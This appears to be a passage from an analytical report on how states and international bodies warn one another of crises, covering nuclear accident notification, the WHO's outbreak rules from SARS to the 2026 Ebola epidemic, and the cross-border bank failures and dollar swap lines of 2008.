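After the Fukushima accident in 2011, other governments mainly lacked a forecast. The IAEA described the state of the reactors but did not predict what might happen next or how bad it could be, because that was not then part of its role. Governments had to judge the danger for themselves. The United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, when Japan had evacuated people within 20. Some countries checked imported Japanese goods against a radiation limit five times as strict as Singapore's, and others thought such checks unnecessary. The first measurements from a country other than Japan reached the IAEA's emergency centre through official channels only on 22 March. Later that year the IAEA's members asked it to provide forecasts in future emergencies.

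The public fared worse. The IAEA held its first press conference on the third day after the earthquake, and heavy traffic crashed its websites. The severity scale added to the confusion. Japan rated its reactors separately and early, then raised the ratings, and each rise looked like fresh bad news. Some foreign authorities disputed the ratings, despite the shared vocabulary that Mengesha values in the IAEA's classification. The earlier case for a short scale with broad levels still holds, but a first rating should come with a warning that it may change, and probably with a second opinion.

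The IAEA was partly investigating itself, and its inquiry is less critical of the agency's performance than of Japan's. The inquiry is still useful evidence because it records awkward details, including the unacknowledged alert. It also describes a failed attempt in 2006 to bring Japan's emergency rules closer to IAEA standards. Officials had assured people living near the plants that a major accident would not happen, and found it hard to explain why residents now needed to prepare for one.

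### When the responsible state says nothing

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in many European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal formed in reactor fuel. The amounts were too small to harm anyone there. The IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. France's radiation safety institute used the readings and weather data to conclude that the release had most likely happened between the Volga and the Urals in late September. It also concluded that an accident of that size in France would have required protecting people for a few kilometres around the site.

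The suspected source was Mayak, a Russian plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used fuel. Its owner, the state company Rosatom, denied any accident, although Russia's weather service had published very high readings from villages nearby. A Russian institute set up a commission with foreign scientists, but the commission did not agree on a source, and Russia has never accepted responsibility.

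Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. The convention covers reprocessing plants, and the ruthenium certainly crossed borders, but it probably had no significance for safety in another country. The duty to report is limited to releases that could affect safety abroad, so it does not give neighbours a general right to know what happened.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval testing range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom specialists. The defence ministry said radiation was normal, but the nearby city of Severodvinsk announced a brief rise on its website and then removed the notice. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said the accident had involved an isotope power source, which produces energy from radioactive decay, for a liquid-fuelled engine. American officials said there had been a nuclear reaction, and many analysts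 connect the explosion with a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" but isotope power sources only in space objects, so if Rosatom's description is accurate, the duty to report may not have applied. Russia, like the other four long-established nuclear powers, had declared in the 1980s that it would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons, but it is not clear that this was such an accident.

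Nyonoksa also exposed a weakness in independent detection, since a government with something to hide may control the closest instruments. The organisation that monitors compliance with the nuclear test ban treaty recorded the blast, but within days several of its stations in Russia that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sharing the data was voluntary, and at least some of the stations later resumed.

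### Whether anyone has used the mandatory article

There seems to be no public record of a state formally reporting an accident under the article that makes notification compulsory. Fukushima was the worst accident since the convention took effect, and the IAEA records that Japan supplied its information under Article 3, which is voluntary. A formal notification could exist on the restricted website without outsiders knowing. But the IAEA's inquiry into Fukushima mentions none, and it is hard to think of an accident more likely to have prompted one.

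States have used the assistance convention. Brazil asked for help under it in 1987 after scavengers in the city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its caesium, killing four people. Governments are probably more willing to invoke a treaty when they will get something in return. Japan asked the IAEA for experts four days after the 2011 earthquake, but the monitoring teams did not come under the assistance convention either.

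The notification convention is useful despite the unused article. Whichever article Japan had in mind, it sent its messages through contact points, forms and a website that existed because of the convention.

### Does detection explain disclosure better than law?

Two Soviet accidents are the strongest evidence that detection abroad leads governments to disclose. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, and most of the fallout landed on Soviet territory. Moscow acknowledged the accident only in 1989. After Chernobyl, fallout reached Scandinavia, and Moscow announced the accident within 12 hours of the radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. No treaty required disclosure in either case.

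The 1957 and 1986 accidents are hard to compare directly. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for a year by 1986, wanted more openness than the leaders of 1957. By some accounts he already favoured an announcement at a Politburo meeting on the Monday morning, before the Swedes had worked out where the cloud came from, so the Swedes may have hastened a statement that was coming anyway. The CIA knew something about the 1957 explosion, but because it did not publicise what it knew, this put little pressure on the Soviet government.

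The 2017 ruthenium release is harder to explain this way. Dozens of laboratories detected it and scientists narrowed down the source, yet Russia's denial has lasted nine years. Chernobyl was too large to deny, with a burning reactor and an evacuated town, and neighbouring countries had cows and crops to protect. In 2017 nobody abroad was in danger, so Russia had little to lose by denying the release. The notification inequality set out earlier predicts that a state expecting neither help nor a penalty will stay silent, however likely discovery is.

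Detection therefore seems to force a government to disclose an accident only when the detection is public and other governments have enough at stake to keep asking. A legal duty does less to overcome a government's wish to stay silent, but it helps a willing government report quickly. The evidence is also biased because it includes only accidents that someone detected or reported, so the only known concealments are those that failed.

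The IAEA has since found a way to rely less on government reports. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and the two governments gave conflicting accounts of the attacks on it. That September the IAEA stationed its own experts at the plant. They could report explosions they heard and power line failures without waiting for either government to acknowledge them, although they could go only where the Russian operators let them.

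## The duty to report an outbreak, from SARS to the 2025 rules

A government can take weeks to notice a new disease, because the first patients seem to have flu or malaria, whereas the Soviet government knew within hours that a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded. Rules on reporting outbreaks therefore have to overcome ignorance as well as secrecy. Both delayed the warning of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a lung disease that spread from southern China in 2003. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, rewrote its rules afterwards.

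### How the news of SARS got out

The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in Guangdong province, according to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. Within about two weeks, a Canadian system that searches the world's press for signs of disease had picked up reports of flu in China, and WHO asked Beijing about them on 5 and 11 December. China replied that its laboratories had examined 23 flu viruses and confirmed that all but one were type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the season, according to *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004).

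The reply to WHO's question about flu may well have been accurate, since later tracing suggests that flu and SARS were both spreading in Guangdong. In 1986 Swedish scientists could tell reactor fallout from bomb debris within hours. No laboratory could have told SARS from flu that quickly in December 2002, because nobody knew the SARS virus existed.

Guangdong informed the central government of the outbreak on 8 February 2003. On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease said to have killed more than 100 people, and on 11 February the health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths. It soon added that the outbreak was coming under control. Later that month a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong infected other people at a Hong Kong hotel, and they started outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and Hong Kong. WHO issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March. SARS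 killed nearly 800 people, but by 5 July health workers had broken every known chain of transmission.

The best evidence that the alerts helped is in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), which its staff wrote during the epidemic. The largest outbreaks were in the four places that had cases before the alerts. After 15 March every country that received an infected traveller, apart from provinces of China, stopped the disease or kept the number of further cases very low. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a few patients infected far more people than the rest. WHO was also judging its own work, and its exception for Chinese provinces covered Taiwan, where an outbreak was growing fast. Still, a hospital that knows what to look for can isolate its first patient, which the hospitals in Hanoi had no chance to do.

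The GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *Asian SARS Outbreak Challenged International and National Responses* (2004) that an initial lack of cooperation from Chinese officials had delayed WHO's response. The Chinese government obstructed WHO teams' entry in early 2003. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals held many more patients than the health ministry admitted, and the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

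China had broken no duty to report, though, because the international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Viet Nam, which reported promptly and asked for help at once, became the first country to stop local transmission of SARS.

### What a government must report, and when the clock starts

WHO's members adopted the new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the rules took effect in 2007. They bind every member that does not reject them within a fixed period, so almost every country is a party. The nuclear notification convention binds only states that choose to join it, and many have not.

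Each government names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends reports to WHO, and at home it gathers information from clinics, ports, laboratories and other ministries. WHO keeps contact points of its own, and somebody must confirm all the contact details every year. (A survey of the people who staff the national offices comes later.)

The trigger no longer depends on the name of the disease. Officials put four questions to any worrying event:

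- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives examples, such as illness among health workers as a sign of serious impact. Even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or any new type of human flu must be reported, without applying the questions. Officials must always apply them to Ebola, cholera and several other diseases. A later section, on tests, covers how consistently officials answer.

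The last question is odd because the prospect of closed borders, which is probably the strongest motive for hiding an outbreak, counts towards the duty to report it.

A government has 24 hours to notify the WHO after assessing an event. National officials should assess an urgent report within 48 hours, so *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* gives the limit as 72 hours from detection. The process could take somewhat longer, because local clinics and provincial offices must pass reports on "immediately", with no set time limit.

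A reporting deadline for national governments does little when the delay occurs before the capital is told. Beijing might not have broken the 2005 rules had they applied in 2003. Guangdong informed it on 8 February, and it informed WHO three days later, on 11 February. Of the 87 days between the first known SARS case and the official report, 84 passed before the province told the capital. By some accounts, national health officials knew about the cases in January, which would mean Beijing took longer to report them.

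The biggest difference from the nuclear system is WHO's right to use unofficial information. WHO may take reports from the press, doctors or other governments and ask the country concerned to verify them. That country must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours and supply what information it has. A Chinese duty officer on the defence telephone link has no such obligation. Countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find infected travellers or contaminated goods from elsewhere, so neighbouring countries can detect an outbreak independently.

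In return, WHO keeps a government's report from general circulation until, for instance, WHO declares an emergency or confirms that the disease has spread abroad. It also offers help and advises other countries against needless travel and trade restrictions. Under the notification model set out earlier, the Regulations raise the chance of discovery, reduce the harm a government suffers from reporting and provide some help, but they contain almost no penalty for silence. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) calls this arrangement a bargain, and doubts that states would accept sanctions for breaking the rules when others have not kept their side.

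Governments do use the system routinely. The United States had reported 24 events by the end of 2011. Half concerned flu, and the others included an oil spill and contamination of the blood-thinning drug heparin.

In a separate step, WHO's director-general can raise a public alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country, and if they do not agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts gives its view. The country may argue its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The director-general makes the final decision. A declaration allows WHO to recommend measures, but governments do not have to follow them.

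### Ebola in 2014

Ebola had been killing people in Guinea since December 2013, but doctors did not identify it until March 2014. Guinea then informed WHO, which published the news on 23 March. A week later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman played it down. In June MSF said the outbreak was out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, more than four months after MSF's first warning. By then the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases.

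The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), six experts led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delays "significant and unjustifiable". In May 2015 the panel still could not explain why warnings between May and July 2014 had produced no adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). It gave some reasons in its final report two months later. Experienced staff had warned that the crisis was worse than people thought, but senior leaders either did not receive the warnings or missed their significance. WHO was also not used to making decisions quickly, and its leaders had been unwilling to stand up to governments. The panel added that under the Regulations the director-general could only declare a full emergency or nothing.

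Fear of the consequences probably mattered too. The Associated Press obtained internal documents in which officials worried in June 2014 that a declaration would anger the African governments concerned and hurt their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic, which must have made officials wary of raising a false alarm.

The economic fear was justified, as nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Occupational Health & Safety's *Absorbing the Lessons of WHO's Ebola Response* (2015) treats the bans as a cause of the late declaration, but the panel lists the two as separate failures. More likely, officials' expectation of bans contributed to the delay. In CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015), Stocking says that bans deter people from declaring an outbreak and keep out supplies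 and staff. Joanne Liu, then the head of MSF, says that a country that declares cholera becomes the pariah of its region.

In September 2014, the United Nations set up a special mission for a joint response to Ebola. According to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*, Stocking told reporters that the mission had not worked well. Aid groups were used to an existing system for coordinating health work, and they had to learn another one during an epidemic.

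### COVID-19, from 30 December to 11 March

WHO's members asked for an independent inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel published its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, in May 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
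| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan, China, send hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, which leak online |
| 31 December | Wuhan publishes a bulletin about 27 cases, and WHO finds it |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies, with 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts governments and publishes a notice |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
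| 13 January | Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee meets and splits; Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency |

The right to use unofficial reports worked here. WHO learned of the cluster from a public bulletin and an email network for disease specialists, and asked Beijing about it within about a day. China took longer to answer than the 24 hours the Regulations allow, though a WHO official later defended its response as prompt.

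Reporting was again weakest at the local level. After SARS, China had built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections straight to Beijing, but the New York Times found that Wuhan officials had kept early cases out of it. On 1 January the city's police announced that they had summoned eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a chat group, had to sign a reprimand. Like the regional official in the earlier model, Li had much to lose from reporting and nothing to gain.

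The Independent Panel concluded that China's local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, and that WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise. It also thought the outbreak probably met the test for an emergency by 22 January, which would make the declaration perhaps eight days late. The committee was almost evenly divided on 22 January.

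Governments then lost more time. On 30 January fewer than 100 people outside China were known to have the virus, in 18 countries. The panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which most governments waited to see what would happen and took serious measures only when their hospitals began to fill, though many restricted travel from China, against WHO's advice. From 2 February the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, but it had too few working tests to tell how far the virus had already spread. On 11 March WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. By then 114 countries had reported some 118,000 cases.

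If cases double every five days, they roughly triple during the eight-day delay before the declaration and grow nearly 300-fold in the 41 days from the declaration to 11 March. The doubling time is an assumption, and no government could have stopped all of that growth. But an earlier declaration would have made little difference in countries whose governments ignored the actual one.

Some governments didn't wait for it. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, and Singapore was checking their temperatures by 3 January. Viet Nam and South Korea also acted early. All four had recent experience of SARS or, in South Korea's case, of MERS in 2015. They acted on the same early notices that other countries had received.

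### Late warnings and ignored warnings

Inquiries tend to treat delay as one thing, but the three outbreaks lost time at different steps.

| Outbreak | First known case to WHO learning of it | WHO learning of it to global alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 87 days | 29 days |
| Ebola, 2014 | about 3 months | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | about 3 to 4 weeks | 30 days |

In the table, WHO's alert of 12 March 2003 is treated as the SARS alarm, and WHO is taken to have learned of the outbreak when China officially reported it. Most of the SARS delay came before WHO had a proper warning. In 2014 the longest delay was inside WHO, which had the information and didn't act on it. Warnings of COVID-19 spread faster than in either earlier case, but most governments then failed to act on them.

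Governments' behaviour does not fully explain the difference in outcomes, because the viruses also differed. People with SARS mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, so isolating the sick was enough to stop the disease. COVID-19 also spread from people who felt well, so a government that reacted in February 2020 exactly as Singapore had in 2003 would still have found it harder to contain.

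WHO acted faster in the Ebola epidemic that began in 2026. On 17 May Tedros declared an emergency over the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the expert committee, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. The rules allow this when the affected countries agree. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Congo's Ituri province, plus two confirmed in Uganda. The total was about a seventh of the number in August 2014.

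The epidemic still became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. By 17 November, WHO (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. In August, Tedros said the disease had "a big head start" (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge*, 2026). Congo's health minister blamed early symptoms that are hard to recognise, which lead infected people to stay at home for longer. There was also no licensed vaccine for this species of the virus, and fighting in eastern Congo made the work more dangerous. Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It had far fewer cases to trace and more experience of stopping Ebola. The same declaration covered both countries, so the alarm cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

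### What governments have changed since

WHO's members amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The date was a year later for four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments, unless they rejected these too.

Some changes directly answer the complaints about 2020. Countries must now put any cluster of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, like the one in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, through the four questions. If a country with a dangerous outbreak turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other governments, where the earlier wording was "may". Each country must name an authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home, alongside the focal point. A new committee will review how well states carry out the Regulations, though in a manner the text calls "non-punitive".

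The Independent Panel had wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak at once, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. Governments granted neither power in full, so WHO still consults the affected country before publishing and needs its permission to enter.

The amendments also created a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one. It applies to a communicable disease that is already a declared emergency and meets four further conditions: it is spreading widely across countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires a faster and fairer joint response by whole governments. A high risk is enough for the first three. Health Policy Watch's *The World Has Won* reported that Clark welcomed the definition. The 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet it in May.

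WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but they cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the plan, laboratories would quickly receive samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new viruses. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO quick access to about 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they were producing, half of it free and half at an affordable price, according to News.at's *WHO-Staaten verlängern Verhandlungen um ein Jahr* (2026). Richer countries want researchers to have anonymous access to the sequences, but poorer countries object that nobody could make anonymous users pay, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027,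 according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The annex's dispute over vaccines also bears on whether governments report outbreaks. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The bans hurt South Africa, which received little in return for reporting. A reliable share of vaccines would be the kind of help that, in the notification model, rewards only governments that report.

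In June 2024 the US State Department said that the amendments fully respected national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, but the next administration rejected them in July 2025 on grounds of sovereignty. President Trump had given notice in January 2025 that the country would leave WHO, and Washington considers the withdrawal complete as of 22 January 2026. The withdrawal's legal standing is less certain, because the United States joined in 1948 on terms that included paying its dues before leaving, and it had not paid them. Argentina has also announced that it is leaving. A non-member can accept the Regulations separately, so Washington could rejoin the warning system without rejoining WHO. If it does not, American disease experts will still hear of most outbreaks through their own offices abroad, but other countries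 will have no firm right to hear of one that starts in the United States.

### One alarm or several levels

Stocking's panel wanted a lower level of alert, so that WHO could raise concern before it was sure. The committee that split over COVID-19 in January 2020 made the same request, saying that a choice between yes and no was too restrictive. The argument is a good one, because early evidence is nearly always uncertain and cautious officials wait longer to raise a bigger alarm. WHO would have found it much easier to issue a lower-level alert in May 2014 or on 22 January 2020. The theory of cheap talk also supports having a few broad levels, as explained earlier.

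Defenders of a single alarm can point to 2009, when WHO used six phases to rank flu by how widely it was spreading. It declared the highest phase for a strain that turned out to be fairly mild, and critics accused it of frightening governments into buying vaccines they didn't need. Japan's changing severity ratings at Fukushima also caused confusion. Every extra level also gives an affected government another threshold to lobby over. Other countries might close their borders at an intermediate alert, penalizing the reporting country sooner, or assume they could safely wait for the highest one before acting.

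The experience of 2020 supports both sides. Many governments seem to have responded more to WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March, which had no legal force, than to its formal declaration six weeks earlier. That suggests that a stronger word gets attention, but also that people discount anything below the strongest one. Taiwan and Singapore needed neither the word nor the declaration, because WHO's ordinary notices already served as a low-level alert for anyone who took them seriously.

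While negotiating the amendments, governments considered a lower "early action alert" but dropped it. They added only the higher level, which can't make warnings earlier because WHO must declare an ordinary emergency first. The new level may also do some harm if ministers take "not a pandemic emergency", a phrase in most of the first reports from Congo, to mean they can relax.

An alert level is more likely to change what governments do if it automatically triggers support, such as money, staff or a share of medicines. The amended Regulations commit WHO to supporting countries in both kinds of emergency, but add little for the higher one. The Pandemic Agreement would add vaccines, but only once its members finish the annex.

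## Joint bodies in banking crises: 2008 and 2023

A government usually has only a weekend to deal with a failing bank, whereas in 2020 acting within a week of a warning about a new disease counted as fast. If the bank operates in several countries, their governments all have to act during that same weekend.

### One bank, several governments

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so even a healthy bank could not repay all its depositors at once. When depositors suspect trouble, each of them does best to withdraw before the others. Regulators therefore try to keep a weak bank going until Friday evening and announce a solution before trading resumes. They have about 52 hours between the close of the New York Stock Exchange on Friday and the opening of the Tokyo exchange on Monday.

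Sometimes they don't even get that. On Thursday 9 March 2023 depositors took more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, and were about to withdraw another $100 billion, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Regulators closed the bank the next day.

An international bank is legally a collection of companies and branches, each answerable to the authorities where it operates, although it looks like one firm to its customers. A buyer may need approval from many of these authorities, and each central bank can create only its own currency. The parts of the bank also depend on the same cash. The Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), a study of the 2008 failures by bank supervisors from the main financial centres, describes supervisors who believe a local bank has ample money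 until they learn that other countries are counting on the same money.

A supervisor who distrusts a foreign parent bank can ring-fence the local part, which means freezing its assets so that they go to local creditors first. This protects local depositors, but it takes away cash that the rest of the bank may need to survive.

An honest warning can make this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a parent bank needs 30 from its foreign subsidiary to last until it finds a buyer. If the host country releases the money and the rescue fails, local depositors lose the 30, and the bank's collapse costs the host economy another 10. If the host freezes the money, the bank certainly collapses, but the host loses only 10. If q is the chance that the rescue works, releasing the money costs the host 40(1 − q) on average, which is less than 10 only when q is above three in four. So if the home regulator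 truthfully reports an even chance of success, the host will freeze the money. If the home government promised to cover the 30, the host would be better off releasing the money, however slim the chance of success.

The Basel Committee thought that home supervisors might withhold bad news for fear that hosts would freeze assets, and that hosts who heard nothing would be more inclined to do so. It also warned that fuller information could lead to more freezing unless governments could offer a cooperative alternative.

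### Memoranda that nobody had to follow

Before 2008, supervisors relied mostly on memoranda of understanding, which are written, non-binding statements of how they intend to cooperate. Most covered routine information exchange but not what to do in a crisis. The European Union did have a crisis memorandum between its supervisors, central banks and finance ministries, which took effect in June 2008. National laws could also restrict communication. Some supervisors could talk to a foreign supervisor but not to a foreign central bank, and a supervisor who received information from one country often needed that country's permission to pass it to another.

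Fortis tested the European memorandum within four months. The Belgian–Dutch bank and insurer, which had a large business in Luxembourg, had overstretched itself by buying part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. In the last week of September 2008 large clients withdrew their deposits, other banks stopped lending to it overnight, and it had to borrow from Belgium's central bank. On Sunday 28 September the three governments agreed to invest a combined 11.2 billion euros. By the following Friday the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts. Belgium took over nearly all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 per cent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

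The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years, yet they assessed Fortis's position differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. In December a Brussels court suspended the Belgian sale because Fortis's shareholders had not voted on it, and the governments and BNP did not complete a renegotiated version until May 2009.

In the same fortnight, Belgium managed to share the cost of rescuing another bank, Dexia, which was Belgian–French with a large presence in Luxembourg. Public and private investors put in 3 billion euros from Belgium and 3 billion from France, and Luxembourg put in 376 million. On 9 October the three governments jointly guaranteed Dexia's borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5 per cent, France 36.5 and Luxembourg 3. The split roughly followed ownership of the bank. Public bodies in Belgium and France already held large stakes, so both governments stood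 to lose from a collapse, and ownership gave them an obvious rule for dividing the bill. Schelling thought bargainers often settle on conspicuous rules of this kind. The guarantee kept Dexia going for a time, but the governments had to rescue it again and break it up in 2011.

Iceland's three big banks collapsed within three days that October. Kaupthing, the last to fail, operated in 13 jurisdictions and made about 70 per cent of its operating profit abroad. On 8 October Iceland's supervisor claimed that Kaupthing would give its German branch enough money to cover every deposit. The next day the supervisor took control of Kaupthing, and Germany froze the branch. Even if the supervisor was sincere, its word alone gave the Germans little reason to expect the money.

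Britain had closed Kaupthing's London subsidiary on 8 October. A sister bank on the Isle of Man had lent the subsidiary about half its assets, and more than £590 million of the island bank's money was stuck in Britain. The island set aside up to £150 million to partly compensate about 10,000 savers.

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, had 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries. Barclays, a British bank, considered buying most of it over the weekend of 13–14 September 2008. To keep customers trading, Barclays would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades until Barclays shareholders could vote on the deal, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Lehman's holding company, which managed the cash for the whole group, filed for bankruptcy early that Monday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to Lehman's American brokerage so that it could sell part of its business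 in an orderly way. Lehman's London firm had relied on the holding company for money and had no other source.

Insolvency officials in at least nine other jurisdictions then took charge of the local parts, and the Basel Committee called the coordination between them limited "at best". Each official had a duty to one company's creditors, which could conflict with helping a counterpart abroad.

The Committee concluded from these cases that governments would probably not follow memoranda in a crisis, because the authorities answer to national bodies for how they protect local interests. Knowing each other better would not have solved this for the Dutch and Belgian governments in the Fortis case, because each could do better for its own taxpayers by leaving the joint deal.

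### A dollar swap, step by step

In the same weeks, central banks moved hundreds of billions of dollars across borders with little dispute. They used swap lines, agreements that let one central bank borrow another's currency.

European and Japanese banks had bought many dollar assets, including American mortgage bonds. They had few dollar deposits, so they financed these assets with short-term dollar loans from other banks. From August 2007, lenders became unwilling to renew these loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create euros but not dollars, and the euro area's foreign reserves were only about $200 billion.

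Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* gives a real example. On 18 March 2020 the ECB drew $36.3 billion from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, for seven days at 0.45 per cent. If the euro was worth $1.10, which is an assumption to keep the sums simple, the swap worked like this:

1. The ECB sells the Fed 33 billion euros at the market rate. The Fed credits $36.3 billion to the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB credits the euros to an account that the Fed holds with it.
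2. At the same time the ECB commits itself to buy the euros back seven days later at the same rate, whatever the market rate is by then.
3. The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area, on terms it sets and against collateral it chooses.
4. After a week the banks repay the ECB. The ECB returns the $36.3 billion with about $3.2 million in interest and gets its euros back.

If a French bank failed to repay, the ECB would take the loss and still owe the Fed the full amount, as the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains. If the euro fell during the week, the Fed would still receive $36.3 billion. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB itself failed to pay, and even then the Fed would hold 33 billion euros.

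The Federal Reserve's swap lines grew more than ninefold in three months. The figures below come from *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge, 2010) and *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018).

| Date | Available | Lent out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | $24 billion | nothing yet |
| Mid-September 2008 | $67 billion | $62 billion |
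| 12 October 2008 | $620 billion | over $330 billion |
| End of October 2008 | no limit for four central banks | $500 billion |
| Week ending 10 December 2008 | no limit for four central banks | over $580 billion |

At the peak, the swaps made up more than a quarter of the Fed's assets. The ECB had borrowed more than $310 billion and the Bank of Japan more than $125 billion. Fourteen central banks eventually had lines, though some, such as those of Brazil and Singapore, never drew on them. The borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Fed closed the lines in February 2010. It reopened five on Sunday and Monday, 9–10 May 2010, when the Greek debt crisis frightened lenders again. The European, British and Japanese central banks had asked for them, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. The Fed made these five lines standing arrangements in 2013, and lending under swap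 lines peaked at $470 billion during the pandemic in 2020. A later section covers their measured effect on markets.

### Why central banks were so fast

Lehman failed on Monday 15 September 2008. The Fed opened swap lines with three more central banks that Thursday and with another four the following Wednesday.

Each swap line was a contract between just two central banks. The Fed had considered lending directly to foreign commercial banks, but it would have had to judge hundreds of borrowers and assets it hardly knew. With the swap lines it could leave that to the ECB or the Bank of Japan, whose staff knew the local banks. On the American side, the committee that sets interest rates could approve a line by conference call, without a vote in Congress or a foreign regulator's consent. Central banks had used swap lines with each other since the 1960s, and the Fed had opened some for a month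 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so by autumn 2008 they had a tested contract to copy. Sheets and colleagues, who were senior Fed and Treasury officials, recall that the committee hardly debated the new lines for rich countries. The Fed could remove the limits on the lines and still keep control because it had to approve each drawing.

The first swap line had taken much longer. Dollar markets seized up in August 2007, but the Fed did not open it until December. Some people in the debate thought foreign central banks should spend their own reserves first, or feared that a dramatic step would frighten investors. The ECB at first preferred to be seen as the Fed's agent in solving an American problem rather than a partner in a shared one. Officials could act within days in September 2008 partly because they had settled the hard questions nine months earlier, when they had more time.

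They also had an easier task than the governments dealing with Fortis. The Fed was making a short, well-secured loan to a borrower that was almost certain to repay, while the governments had to decide whose taxpayers would take a loss. Some of the difference in speed therefore comes from the problem, not the channel. It also helped that the Fed had a direct interest in lending, because without the lines, European banks short of dollars would have sold American mortgages and bid up American interest rates.

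### What the reformers built

Central banks had no comparable answer for a bank that had lost its investors' money, and after 2008 governments tried to create one. In November 2011 the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed the FSB's standard, which included the crisis management groups described earlier, one for each very large bank. Each group's members sign a cooperation agreement for that bank, setting out who will do what and which information they will share. These agreements are generally no more binding than the old memoranda.

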